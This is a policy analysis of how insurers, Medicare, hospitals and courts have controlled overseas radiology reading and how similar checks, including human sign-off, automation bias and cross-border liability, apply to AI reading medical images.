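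### Firm B and the insurance it could not buy

Levy and Yu studied two Indian firms, Firm A and Firm B, that were trying to enter the American overnight radiology market by 2003. Firm A was run by two American board-certified radiologists who had returned to India for personal reasons. Firm B tried to recruit radiologists like them and failed.

Firm B modelled its next service on American teaching hospitals, where residents (doctors still in specialist training) often read scans under a senior radiologist's supervision. Because an American radiologist would review any overnight read the next morning anyway, the firm offered fully trained Indian radiologists as "Virtual Residents", who would send preliminary reports straight to American emergency rooms.

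Firm B ran a pilot for several months but could not get malpractice insurance unless a board-certified radiologist in India reviewed the reports before they went out, and it had already failed to hire one. Hospitals would not buy an uninsured service, so the firm closed it. The service had seemed reasonable, since a radiologist with years of practice in India plausibly reads a head scan at least as well as an American trainee.

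Levy and Yu explain that the insurers' conditions also affected customers. To get malpractice cover, a radiologist needed an American residency, American board examinations, a licence in the patient's state and privileges at the hospital. A doctor who referred a scan to someone without these qualifications risked their own cover. So even an emergency doctor who was happy with Firm B's reports had a reason not to use them.

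Firm A also employed radiologists who had only Indian qualifications. They assisted its board-certified radiologists with American scans, much as residents do in an American hospital, and the firm stayed in business. The insurers evidently objected more to Firm B's lack of a board-certified supervisor than to scans being read in India. Nothing in Levy and Yu's account suggests that any insurer tested the accuracy of Firm B's readers. The insurers seem to have relied on board certification instead.

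Firm B sounds a lot like Wipro, whose 12 readers in Bangalore had no American licence or certification. In a 2004 pilot project, they read scans for a handful of American hospitals, according to The Seattle Times. But Levy and Yu do not name Firm B, and its Virtual Residents were meant to report directly to the emergency room. A Wipro manager told The New York Times that the Indian doctors' interpretations instead went first to licensed radiologists on Wipro's American payroll, who then consulted the client's radiologist. Wipro may have run both arrangements at different times, or Firm B may be another company.

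The same manager put Wipro's cost at about half the American cost and said that the business could not grow without more radiologists trained in India. Although there was money to be made, Firm B could not get past the insurers.

Firm B later found work that needed no board certification. It began building three-dimensional models of organs from CT slices, which specially trained technologists do in American hospitals. A large teaching hospital that Levy and Yu call Hospital X tested the firm's work. For more than six months, Firm B processed duplicates of the hospital's night and weekend cases for free, while the hospital's staff criticised the results and kept using their own. After seven months the staff could not tell Firm B's work from theirs, and the hospital hired the firm.

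Hospital X tested the work itself, whereas the insurers had looked at qualifications. It could do so because the job had written protocols and the hospital had its own results to compare with. It also had a strong reason to test, since good technologists were scarce and night shifts were hard to staff.

### Medicare's refusal to pay

Section 1862(a)(4) of the Social Security Act (42 U.S.C. 1395y(a)(4)) bars Medicare from paying for services furnished outside the United States. Levy and Yu trace the restriction to worries such as patients going to Mexico or Canada for treatment. The exceptions fit that explanation. They cover, for example, a patient whose nearest suitable hospital is across the border, an emergency in Canada on the way between Alaska and another state, and treatment on a ship within six hours of an American port.

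The legal bar on Medicare payment for services provided outside the United States also applies to teleradiology, in which the scan is sent abroad but the patient stays in the country. In February 2007, CMS's *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007) clarified in the Medicare manual that Medicare will not pay for a medical service, "or a portion of it", that an American provider subcontracts to someone located abroad. The manual's example is a radiologist in India who analyses the scan of a patient in the United States. Medicare will pay neither the radiologist nor the American facility for the work done in India.

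The rule applies regardless of the radiologist's competence. A New York practice asked AAPC, an organisation for medical billing staff, about a patient who had insisted on the practice's most senior radiologist. He was in Europe, so the practice sent him the scan and he sent back a report. AAPC answered that the practice could not bill Medicare for the report, though it could have done so if he had read the scan in the United States under the same licence.

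This rule did much to create the preliminary-read business. Kalyanpur explained in 2003 that unless somebody sorted every case by insurer as it arrived, it was simpler for the overnight reader to give a preliminary report on all of them and let the local group issue the final one. Hospitals are reluctant to check a trauma patient's insurance before deciding where to send the scan, so Medicare's condition also affected how scans paid for by private insurers were read. Possanza and Murphy warned that mistakes could expose the hospital to civil and criminal actions over false claims.

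Patients with private insurance thus got a second reading partly because of a rule about people seeking treatment in Mexico, and partly because local groups had their own reasons to want one. Firm A provided full reads of daytime X-rays to Singapore from Bangalore, which is some evidence that final reads would have moved abroad without the American restrictions. But Singapore's market differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the payment rule.

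Nighthawk responded by buying a company whose doctors all worked in the United States. Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS makes it specific* reports that Nighthawk paid $53 million in 2007 for the Radlinx Group, the third-largest American teleradiology company. A Nighthawk executive said the purchase should ease concerns about Medicare interpretations performed abroad.

Possanza and Murphy wrote in 2007 that Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, refused payment in much the same way. Under the current regulation, *Medical and Other Health Services* in the Code of Federal Regulations, Medicare still pays for doctors' services abroad only in connection with a hospital stay abroad that it covers. The radiologist's location also affects payment within the United States. *CMS and Medicare Administrators Offer Guidance on Telemedicine and Teleradiology Billing* (West, 2026) describes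 instructions from the company that administers Medicare in Texas, under which payment for a radiologist who reads from home for a practice in another state is based on where the home is.

### Does the location rule reach software?

Suppose a hospital in Ohio sends a Medicare patient's scan to a program running on a server in Ireland, and a radiologist in Ohio uses the result. The manual's section on foreign services does not mention software, and its only example involves a person, so whether the program's work counts as a foreign service depends on how the wording is interpreted.

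The words "a portion of it" favour applying the rule, because the hospital has paid a supplier abroad to analyse the scan, which is what the radiologist in India was doing. The counterargument is that the Ohio radiologist performs the whole service in Ohio and uses the program as an instrument, so the location of the server matters no more than the location of the factory that made the scanner. This argument looks stronger when the radiologist really interprets the images than when the program drafts the report and the radiologist barely changes it.

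It is also unclear what has to be abroad. The statute concerns services *furnished* outside the United States, which suggests the place where the computing happens. The manual's clarification concerns a subcontractor *located* outside the United States, which suggests the company's address. An Indian developer that rents servers in Virginia might therefore count as domestic under the statute but foreign under the manual. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run, and uses it on its own machines, no foreign supplier takes part in the service.

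Medicare receives bills for imaging AI. A newsletter headline in Radiology Business' *Policy* (2025) put the imaging AI payments that Medicare had denied at $16 million. If CMS or a court applied the location rule to software and the test were where the server is, the rule would probably achieve little, because a software firm can quickly switch to an American data centre. The rule kept final reads in the United States because radiologists are scarce and hard to move, and Nighthawk had to buy a company to get round it.

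### Insurers and the end of "silent AI"

Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI because the policies did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" cover with the situation about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

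The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These policies cover a business for harm it causes to other people and their property. The insurer Berkley had introduced a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy in 2025. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these exclusions.

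| Exclusion | Cover it applies to | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
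| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Claims over any use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content from a third party |

State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI damages from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. It is less clear how many customers now have policies with these exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

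Insurers' worry about AI is reasonable, because one fault can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. Teleradiology was easier to insure. A tired radiologist in Zurich might miss a bleed, but that would not cause other radiologists to miss bleeds the same night. Insurers also had long experience with claims against board-certified American radiologists, and there is little comparable history for AI.

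Even so, the exclusions do much less to control AI than the refusal to insure Firm B did to control overnight reading. Firm B had to give up its overnight reads because its customers insisted on insurance. A company that uses a chatbot to advise its own customers can keep using it after its insurer adds CG 40 47 to the policy, and may not notice the change. Someone the chatbot harms could then have to seek compensation from an uninsured operator or a developer in another country.

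The exclusions are also blunter than the malpractice insurers' terms, which required Firm B to put a board-certified reviewer in the chain to get cover. CG 40 47 treats a carefully tested system and an untested one alike. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should demand better practice from policyholders instead of excluding AI. It cites the insurers that guaranteed subprime mortgage products they could not assess and so helped to spread the financial crisis. But that example can also support exclusions, since an insurer that cannot assess a risk may do less damage by not covering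 it.

Some AI losses are still insured. According to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*, existing policies already cover most of them, except for general liability policies. The article's claim that professional liability policies have no AI exclusions is too strong, given Berkley's exclusion. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals knew of a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some losses were expressly insured, some were excluded, and some were neither expressly insured nor excluded.

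Some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. But Insurance News, an Australian outlet, reports that most insurers worldwide draw on ISO's wording, so the American exclusions may spread. For now, a hospital in Leeds could be insured against an error made by its software while the software's American developer is not.

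Malpractice insurance for doctors is the closest AI counterpart to Firm B's problem, and insurers there have been more accommodating. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim. Some competitors were adding special terms for practices that relied heavily on AI, and those terms may distinguish between FDA-approved and experimental tools. Making that distinction is much like requiring board certification, since the insurer relies on someone else to judge quality.

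### How a hospital admits a program

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, sets out a procedure, much like credentialing, for how a radiology practice should choose and supervise AI.

A doctor who wants a new model, called its "clinical champion", proposes it to a governance group that includes at least one physician who will be qualified to use the model. The champion does not sit on the group, and neither should the developer while the group discusses the developer's product. The practice decides in advance what performance it will accept, and local experts then test the model on local data, sometimes on a system separate from patient care. If the group accepts the model, the practice records its version, purpose and test results. The practice then keeps monitoring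 performance and may track how often doctors override the model's output.

This is stricter than what most hospitals ask of a radiologist. Credentialing mainly examines someone's record, while the College wants a trial on the practice's own scans, like the one Hospital X gave Firm B. The difference is justified because the scanner's manufacturer, the image settings and the mix of patients can all change how well a model performs. Credentialing by proxy would therefore work poorly for AI. A hospital could rely on another's checks on security or FDA clearance, but a model's good results in Boston would not be enough to show how well it performs on the hospital's own patients.

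Updates also make it difficult to grant privileges to an AI model as a hospital would to a radiologist, because the developer can replace the model overnight. The College therefore wants developers to notify customers before installing a new version.

The College calls its document an educational tool and cautions against using it in court as a standard of care, so a hospital that ignores it breaks no rule. The document recommends extra oversight for models that the FDA does not regulate, including generative ones. It does not require developers to carry insurance or have an office in the hospital's country, whereas the College's 2003 task force accepted a company's overseas readers only with suitable liability cover. A hospital could follow every step of the AI procedure and still buy from a foreign developer that could not pay for a serious mistake.

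### A buyer with something to lose

Private gatekeepers worked in teleradiology because a hospital stood between the distant reader and the patient. The hospital chose the reading company and could be sued for choosing badly. Insurers' refusal to cover Firm B mattered only because hospitals and referring doctors would not buy without cover, and Medicare's refusal to pay mattered because they wanted to be reimbursed. AI sold directly to consumers has no such intermediary, and someone who shows a chatbot a photograph of an X-ray doesn't ask whether the developer has malpractice insurance.

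These gatekeepers protect patients when doing so serves their own interests, which it sometimes does not. Medicare's rule excluded the senior radiologist in Europe just as it would have excluded someone unqualified. Insurers may have turned down competent readers at Firm B because asking for a certificate was cheaper than testing them.

A government could make insurers gatekeepers for foreign AI by requiring operators in high-stakes uses to carry insurance that covers AI errors, much as health providers in the EU are already expected by law to be insured. An operator whose policy excluded AI could then not use the system, just as the lack of cover stopped Firm B's overnight reads. But insurers might refuse to cover any system whose risk they could not price, which would keep out good systems along with bad ones. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*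 (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build up an American AI insurance market that would speed the adoption of AI instead of slowing it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may cover AI risk for an extra premium instead of excluding it.

In American radiology, the incentive to check AI currently falls on its buyers. The College holds that practices and their physicians ultimately bear liability for the care they give with AI. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) also reports that malpractice law generally assigns negligence to the physician, that hospitals may share the risk, and that software vendors' exposure remains limited. Doctors therefore have good reason to use the software carefully, but the developer, the only party able to correct the model, has much less at stake.

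## The local doctor who signs the report

Much of the control that hospitals, insurers and Medicare had over readers abroad depended on the local radiologist who signed the final read the next morning. That radiologist had a local licence, malpractice insurance and an office that a patient's lawyer could find. AI companies now sell a similar arrangement. With Mosaic Drafting, for example, software writes the report and a radiologist signs it. How much the signature protects the patient depends on what the radiologist does before signing.

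### What the morning read did

The local doctor's final read checked the overnight doctor's work and let the local group bill Medicare. Because the local doctor also signed the report, a patient with a complaint did not have to pursue anyone in Sydney.

The local doctor checked the preliminary read only the next morning, when the patient might already have had surgery or gone home because of it. The hospital can call back a patient whose fracture the overnight reader missed, but it can't undo an operation.

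A practice could also keep signing and billing for reports without checking the overnight reads. Brice found overnight companies considering a move into final reads in 2003, because these paid better and would spare local radiologists from going through the previous night's scans. Medicare patients' scans could go to readers inside the United States, and the other 80% could go abroad. But practices would lose their test of the overnight readers' reliability. Virtual Radiologic hired a separate group of radiologists in the United States for daytime final reads. Nighthawk stayed out of final reads at that point because it did not want radiologists to see it as a competitor.

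### Collaborative reading

In Wipro's Bangalore service, which the company sold as "collaborative reading", an American radiologist still signed the report, but radiologists in Bangalore did much of the work first. A junior radiologist there studied the scan, earlier reports and the patient's information, and dictated a draft. A subspecialist in Bangalore checked the draft against the images and approved it. The American radiologist, who could consult the subspecialist online or by phone, then viewed the images with the draft as a guide, edited the findings and signed.

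Brice reports that Wipro handled 10,000 studies this way for four unnamed American customers in about a year from September 2002. The company claimed that the American radiologists became 30% to 40% more productive, partly offset by a 15% to 20% rise in the cost per study. If productivity means studies per hour, each study took the signing radiologist 23% to 29% less time. These are the seller's figures, but they suggest that the radiologists did not usually sign drafts unread, since that would have saved far more time.

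Leonard Berlin, who chaired radiology at Rush North Shore Medical Center in Chicago, thought the arrangement might well be lawful. He compared it to the informal opinions that hospital doctors ask of colleagues every day, and saw no legal problem if the readers in India left the decision to him. He worried more about a malpractice trial, and told Brice that a shrewd plaintiff's lawyer knows that "anything that looks odd will influence a jury in the plaintiff's favor". The American who signed would therefore carry the risk of an unfamiliar arrangement even if it was legal.

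Moore and colleagues asked the American College of Radiology's ethics committee about reports on scans that someone abroad had read first. The committee answered that a radiologist who has not personally interpreted the images acts unethically by signing in a way that makes people believe otherwise. The ruling is about the false impression, so a radiologist who stated plainly that a doctor in Bangalore had read the scan would arguably not breach it.

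The task force's own principles were stricter. They called for payment only when the same person interpreted the scan and submitted the report. They also called for doctors to "independently interpret" studies first read outside the United States. Wipro's customers could satisfy the ethics committee by examining the images themselves, but it is much less clear that a radiologist who starts from someone else's draft is interpreting independently.

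### Seventy thousand signatures

An American prosecution shows how hard it can be to establish whether the doctor who signed a report had looked at the scan, though the case involved no foreign readers. Rajashakher Reddy, a board-certified radiologist, owned Reddy Solutions in Atlanta, which read scans remotely for hospitals in the Southeast and issued up to 2,000 reports a day. Technicians called radiology practice assistants drafted many of the reports, although they were not qualified to make a diagnosis.

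Prosecutors argued that Reddy signed thousands of these drafts without opening the images, or had staff sign them with his password. According to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), he signed over 70,000 reports in eight months, but computer records showed him viewing images fewer than 5,900 times. Dozens of reports were signed in his name while he was on planes without internet access. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he told employees to destroy the viewing records and fabricate new ones. A jury convicted him on 32 of 37 counts, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and $919,000 in restitution.

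In *United States of America versus Rajashakher P. Reddy* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit vacated all the convictions and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had excluded the evidence of Benjamin Sacks, a radiologist who had checked 1,060 of the reports against the images and agreed with 1,053. The appeals court held that the jury should have heard about this review, because such close agreement made it more likely that a radiologist had done the original reading. It still called the government's circumstantial evidence strong. The government had no evidence that any patient was harmed.

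The viewing records were also weaker evidence than they first appeared, and the company's own IT director called them "junk". They included images opened through the company's main server in Atlanta but not those opened through servers at client sites, and Reddy said he had spent much of his time at one client hospital. They listed another of the company's doctors, who had worked at the same hospital, with 64 viewings and about 7,077 reports. For 4 July 2007 they showed Reddy viewing 26 images and signing 253 reports, but the assistant who worked with him that day testified to receiving his feedback on hundreds of reports.

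Reddy's name was on the reports, but the parties disputed whether he had looked at the scans. Six years after he signed the reports, the courts still had not settled the question. The morning read and collaborative reading have the same weakness, because a signature proves who is responsible for a report but not that the signer reviewed the scan.

A review like Sacks's would be much weaker evidence that a radiologist had checked the reports if AI had drafted them. Agreement with a second radiologist helped Reddy only because his assistants seemed unlikely to have been so accurate alone, as his lawyers argued. A good AI system's drafts could be accurate even if nobody checked them. A hospital would therefore need reliable records of which images the radiologist opened and for how long, which Reddy's company lacked.

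Nobody proved harm in Atlanta, but prosecutors in a Maryland case linked a patient's death to an unqualified reading. Staff at Alpha Diagnostics misread a woman's chest X-ray, which allowed her to go ahead with elective surgery. She bled heavily afterwards, her heart failure worsened, and she died six days after the misreading. The company billed Medicare as though a licensed radiologist had read the X-ray, according to the Department of Justice, and its head, Chikvashvili, received a ten-year sentence.

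### When the AI is wrong

A conscientious radiologist who examines every image may still be a poor check if the draft sways their judgement. Researchers first described this problem in aviation and call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, treats a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

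*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, tested the effect of false alarms instead. Nine readers each looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on the same 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | The same scans rated clear, false AI alarm |
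|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but only the very experienced aneurysm readers were unaffected, and the brain-scan percentages come from 30 readings per group. The mammogram study is larger and more worrying, because even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Its figures don't represent rates in ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the test cases. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

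A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, measured how AI feedback changes diagnostic accuracy. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could change their minds. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6. On these figures, the feedback would raise accuracy overall if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or more than about 42% of the time for students.

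So an AI system can make a radiologist more accurate overall even if the radiologist is poor at catching its mistakes. A hospital choosing software mostly cares about overall accuracy, but the cases where the AI is wrong matter much more to a regulator that counts the radiologist as a safety measure.

The participants in the radiography experiment formed their own opinion first, which may be why wrong feedback did fairly modest damage. In collaborative reading, by contrast, the American radiologist had the draft from the start. Forming an opinion first is closer to the independent interpretation that the College's task force wanted, but it loses most of the time that a draft saves.

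A study of trainee radiologists suggests that AI can also make people more confident in an opinion without re-examining it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees who changed a mammogram's rating gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out a finding they had missed. Those who kept their rating but changed their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

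Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Another approach is for the AI to show how uncertain its finding is in each case. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports that one such system for mammograms had a sensitivity of 93%, meaning it caught 93% of cancers. This figure does not show whether radiologists became better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

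These experiments mostly used short prompts, such as a category or a mark on an image, whereas products like Mosaic Drafting write a whole report. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that fluent, assured text could make readers defer to it more than its content deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The current wording of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

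Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. Laux and Ruschemeier also consider the duty hard to enforce. The chest X-ray finding supports their view, since those clinicians were warned and still followed the wrong advice.

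Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control. This rule is the article's closest equivalent to the second read in overnight teleradiology, but it doesn't cover medical images.

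The article does not require the overseer to hold a licence or to be in the same country as the people affected. On the face of it, a company could meet the duty with staff in a third country whom no European patient could identify. The teleradiology signature, by contrast, was valuable largely because the signer was local. Medical licensing law may still require a local doctor for a diagnosis, but there is no equivalent profession for hiring or credit decisions.

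The duty does not yet apply. It will cover AI in medical devices from August 2028, but might be narrower by then than it is now written. Taylor Wessing describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the medical device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

### Reports that no doctor reads

Some developers want to remove the signature for easy cases. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. European screening programmes have each mammogram read twice, and around 97% turn out to be normal. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software does not classify as clearly normal.

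Vara monitors each screening site instead of having a doctor check each of those cases. It tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, the cancer detection rate and the share of women recalled for more tests. If the figures move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. This could catch a problem that a tired individual would never notice, such as a new scanner that degrades the software's results. But the monitoring relies on totals, so it would probably not pick up a single missed tumour.

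The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the product, PRAIM, tested radiologists reading mammograms with AI support, not AI clearing them alone. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Those who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer recalls. This is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, but much weaker evidence about what happens when no radiologist reads the mammogram.

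Vara presents its monitoring as the human oversight that the AI Act requires. That is a fair reading of much of Article 14, which requires that people can understand, monitor and stop a system, but not that they approve each result. The monitoring fits less well with the requirement that people can override the output "in any particular situation", because nobody sees the individual mammograms that the software clears. But the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so Vara could argue that its monitoring is sufficient.

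A British trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram, while keeping the first (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). It should produce much better evidence on whether two human readers are necessary, but less on whether software could read mammograms without any.

Developers have been working towards the same goal for chest X-rays for several years. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a retrospective study of 1,529 patients in which the ChestLink system had nearly 27 percent higher sensitivity for abnormal X-rays than radiologists' reports. A system that flags more X-rays can reach high sensitivity more easily, since one that flagged them all would miss nothing. After a debate at radiologists' main American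 conference in 2025, 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll agreed that current AI was not accurate or reliable enough to read chest X-rays alone, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*.

### Who should carry the blame

The best argument for requiring a human signature is that it gives the patient someone to hold responsible. If a hospital uses drafts from Bangalore or from an American company's model, its patients can complain to a local licensing board about the doctor who signed and sue that doctor in a local court, even if the doctor never looked at the scan. Prosecutors could charge Reddy because he had put his name to the reports.

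Malpractice insurance may not protect the doctor who signs. Moore and colleagues asked American malpractice insurers how they treated teleradiology. One in Boston, which had no experience of such claims, said it might require its doctors to indemnify it, so the doctor would ultimately pay. An AI exclusion in a malpractice policy could also leave the doctor to pay. A rule that relies on signatures should therefore also require the signer's insurance to cover errors in the draft.

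Supporters also expect responsibility to make the signer careful. It probably does to some extent, but the experiments suggest that care is not enough when the AI is wrong. Pay can also discourage care. Reddy Solutions, for example, paid its other radiologists by the volume and complexity of their work.

The main objection is that signers take the blame for things they barely control. A radiologist cannot correct the model and may not set the pace of work. Radiology Business' *Teleradiologist shares ‘harrowing’ story of being arrested mid-interpretation* gives the account of a doctor who read scans remotely for a practice that, unknown to the doctor, was paying people to have unnecessary tests. The owners went to prison, but the doctor was also arrested, in 2017, and was then excluded from Medicaid, which damaged the doctor's career. The fraud had nothing to do with drafts, and this is only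 the doctor's side of the story, but it shows how a remote signer can get caught up in the problems of a business that others run.

Defenders of the signature can reply that radiologists are free to refuse, and scarce enough for a refusal to matter. That is a reasonable answer for an experienced consultant, but much less convincing for someone reviewing an AI system's hiring or credit decisions, who may have no professional body to support them and little chance of finding another job on the same terms.

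A law could keep the signing doctor liable to the patient but let the doctor or their insurer recover the compensation from the developer when an error in the AI's draft caused the harm. That would put more of the cost on the party able to fix the model. It only helps if the developer can be made to pay, and a developer in another country may have no assets where the doctor lives.

Vara's approach puts responsibility closer to the party with control, because the company built the software, monitors it and can switch a site back to human reading. But the patient no longer has a local doctor to hold responsible. If an Austrian screening programme adopted the software and it cleared a mammogram that showed a tumour, no radiologist would have read the image, and the woman would have to bring a claim against the programme or a company in Berlin.

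## Suing a provider in another country

An Austrian woman with a claim against a company in Berlin can sue fairly easily by cross-border standards, because EU countries share rules on lawsuits. A woman in Ohio has much less to rely on if a radiologist in Sydney misses her brain bleed. Ohio's medical board can suspend the radiologist's licence, but it cannot pay for the patient's care, so she has to sue.

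An Ohio court may have no power over the radiologist. If it does, it may have to apply law that favours the defendant. If the plaintiff wins, she may still be unable to collect the money in Australia. Different rules govern jurisdiction, applicable law and enforcement, and winning on one issue does little to help with the others.

### Which court can hear the claim

An American court can hear a claim against a defendant from outside its state only if a state statute, known as a long-arm statute, covers what the defendant did and the constitutional guarantee of due process allows the case. To decide whether due process allows it, a judge considers whether the defendant chose to deal with the state, whether the claim relates to those dealings, and whether it is reasonable to make the defendant answer the claim there.

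When a patient travels to a doctor and then goes home, the doctor usually cannot be sued in the patient's home courts. In *Wright v. Yackley* (1972), a woman had moved from South Dakota to Idaho, and her old doctor sent copies of her prescriptions to an Idaho pharmacy without charge. She blamed the drugs for an injury and sued in Idaho. The federal appeals court for much of the western United States, the Ninth Circuit, held that she could not sue the doctor there. It reasoned that the doctor had not sought work in Idaho, and that if claims followed patients wherever they moved, malpractice would become "a portable tort".

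In *Prince v. Urban* (1996), the California Court of Appeal followed *Wright* in a case the majority called close. Traci Prince, who had chronic migraines, went from California to a headache clinic in Chicago. After she went home, the clinic's doctors advised her by telephone at $10 a call and phoned prescriptions to a California pharmacy. The drugs left her so confused that she needed hospital treatment to come off them. The court ruled that she had to sue in Illinois, because she had sought out the doctors there and the calls only followed up that treatment. It also worried that specialists would stop following up patients from other states if they could be sued in those states. One of the three judges dissented.

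The California Court of Appeal contrasted Prince's case with two federal appeals decisions from 1990 that let patients sue out-of-state doctors in the patients' own states. In *Bullion v. Gillespie*, a California urologist had enrolled a Texas woman in an experimental programme, mailed her the drug and kept in touch with her Texas doctor. In *Kennedy v. Freeman*, a doctor in Texas misread a tissue sample sent by an Oklahoma doctor, and the patient developed malignant melanoma. The Texas doctor had never sought business in Oklahoma, but he had diagnosed a patient there by mail, which was enough for the patient to sue him there. *Kennedy* closely resembles a nighthawk read, except that the doctor examined tissue rather than a CT scan.

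Judges have disagreed about where remote advice takes place. In 1978 a federal court in Montana let a patient sue a Utah eye surgeon who had told the patient's wife by telephone that her husband could go back to work. The court treated the advice as a diagnosis given in Montana. The California judges thought this plainly wrong, because the surgeon had made the mistake in Utah.

A Florida case raises the same disagreement about a radiologist. In *Thorpe v. Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center* (2025), a woman had cancer surgery in New York, where a radiologist interpreted her follow-up MRI. She later moved back to Florida, and her doctors there used the New York reports. Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal held that a report written in New York did not become a Florida service when it reached Florida. Another Florida appeals court had interpreted the long-arm statute differently, so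 the Sixth District certified a conflict, and the Florida Supreme Court heard argument in May 2026 (The Florida Channel, *5/7/26 Florida Supreme Court Oral Arguments*, 2026).

A nighthawk reader probably gets little protection from *Thorpe*, because the patient in that case was in New York when the radiologist read her scan. Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal also accepted that a harmful communication sent into Florida can count as an act committed there, and a wrong report sent straight to a Florida emergency room reasonably fits that description.

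When the patient stays at home and the doctor is remote, recent decisions favour the patient. The legal reporter Boleman describes *Corradi v. Kolls*, in which a doctor in North Carolina examined a patient in Virginia by telemedicine, and a federal judge treated the doctor's alleged mistakes as having happened in Virginia. Bloomberg Law's *North Dakota Doctors Face Medical Malpractice Suit in Minnesota* (2024) reports that a Minnesota appeal court likewise required two North Dakota doctors to defend a claim in Minnesota over a man who died after they consulted remotely on his care.

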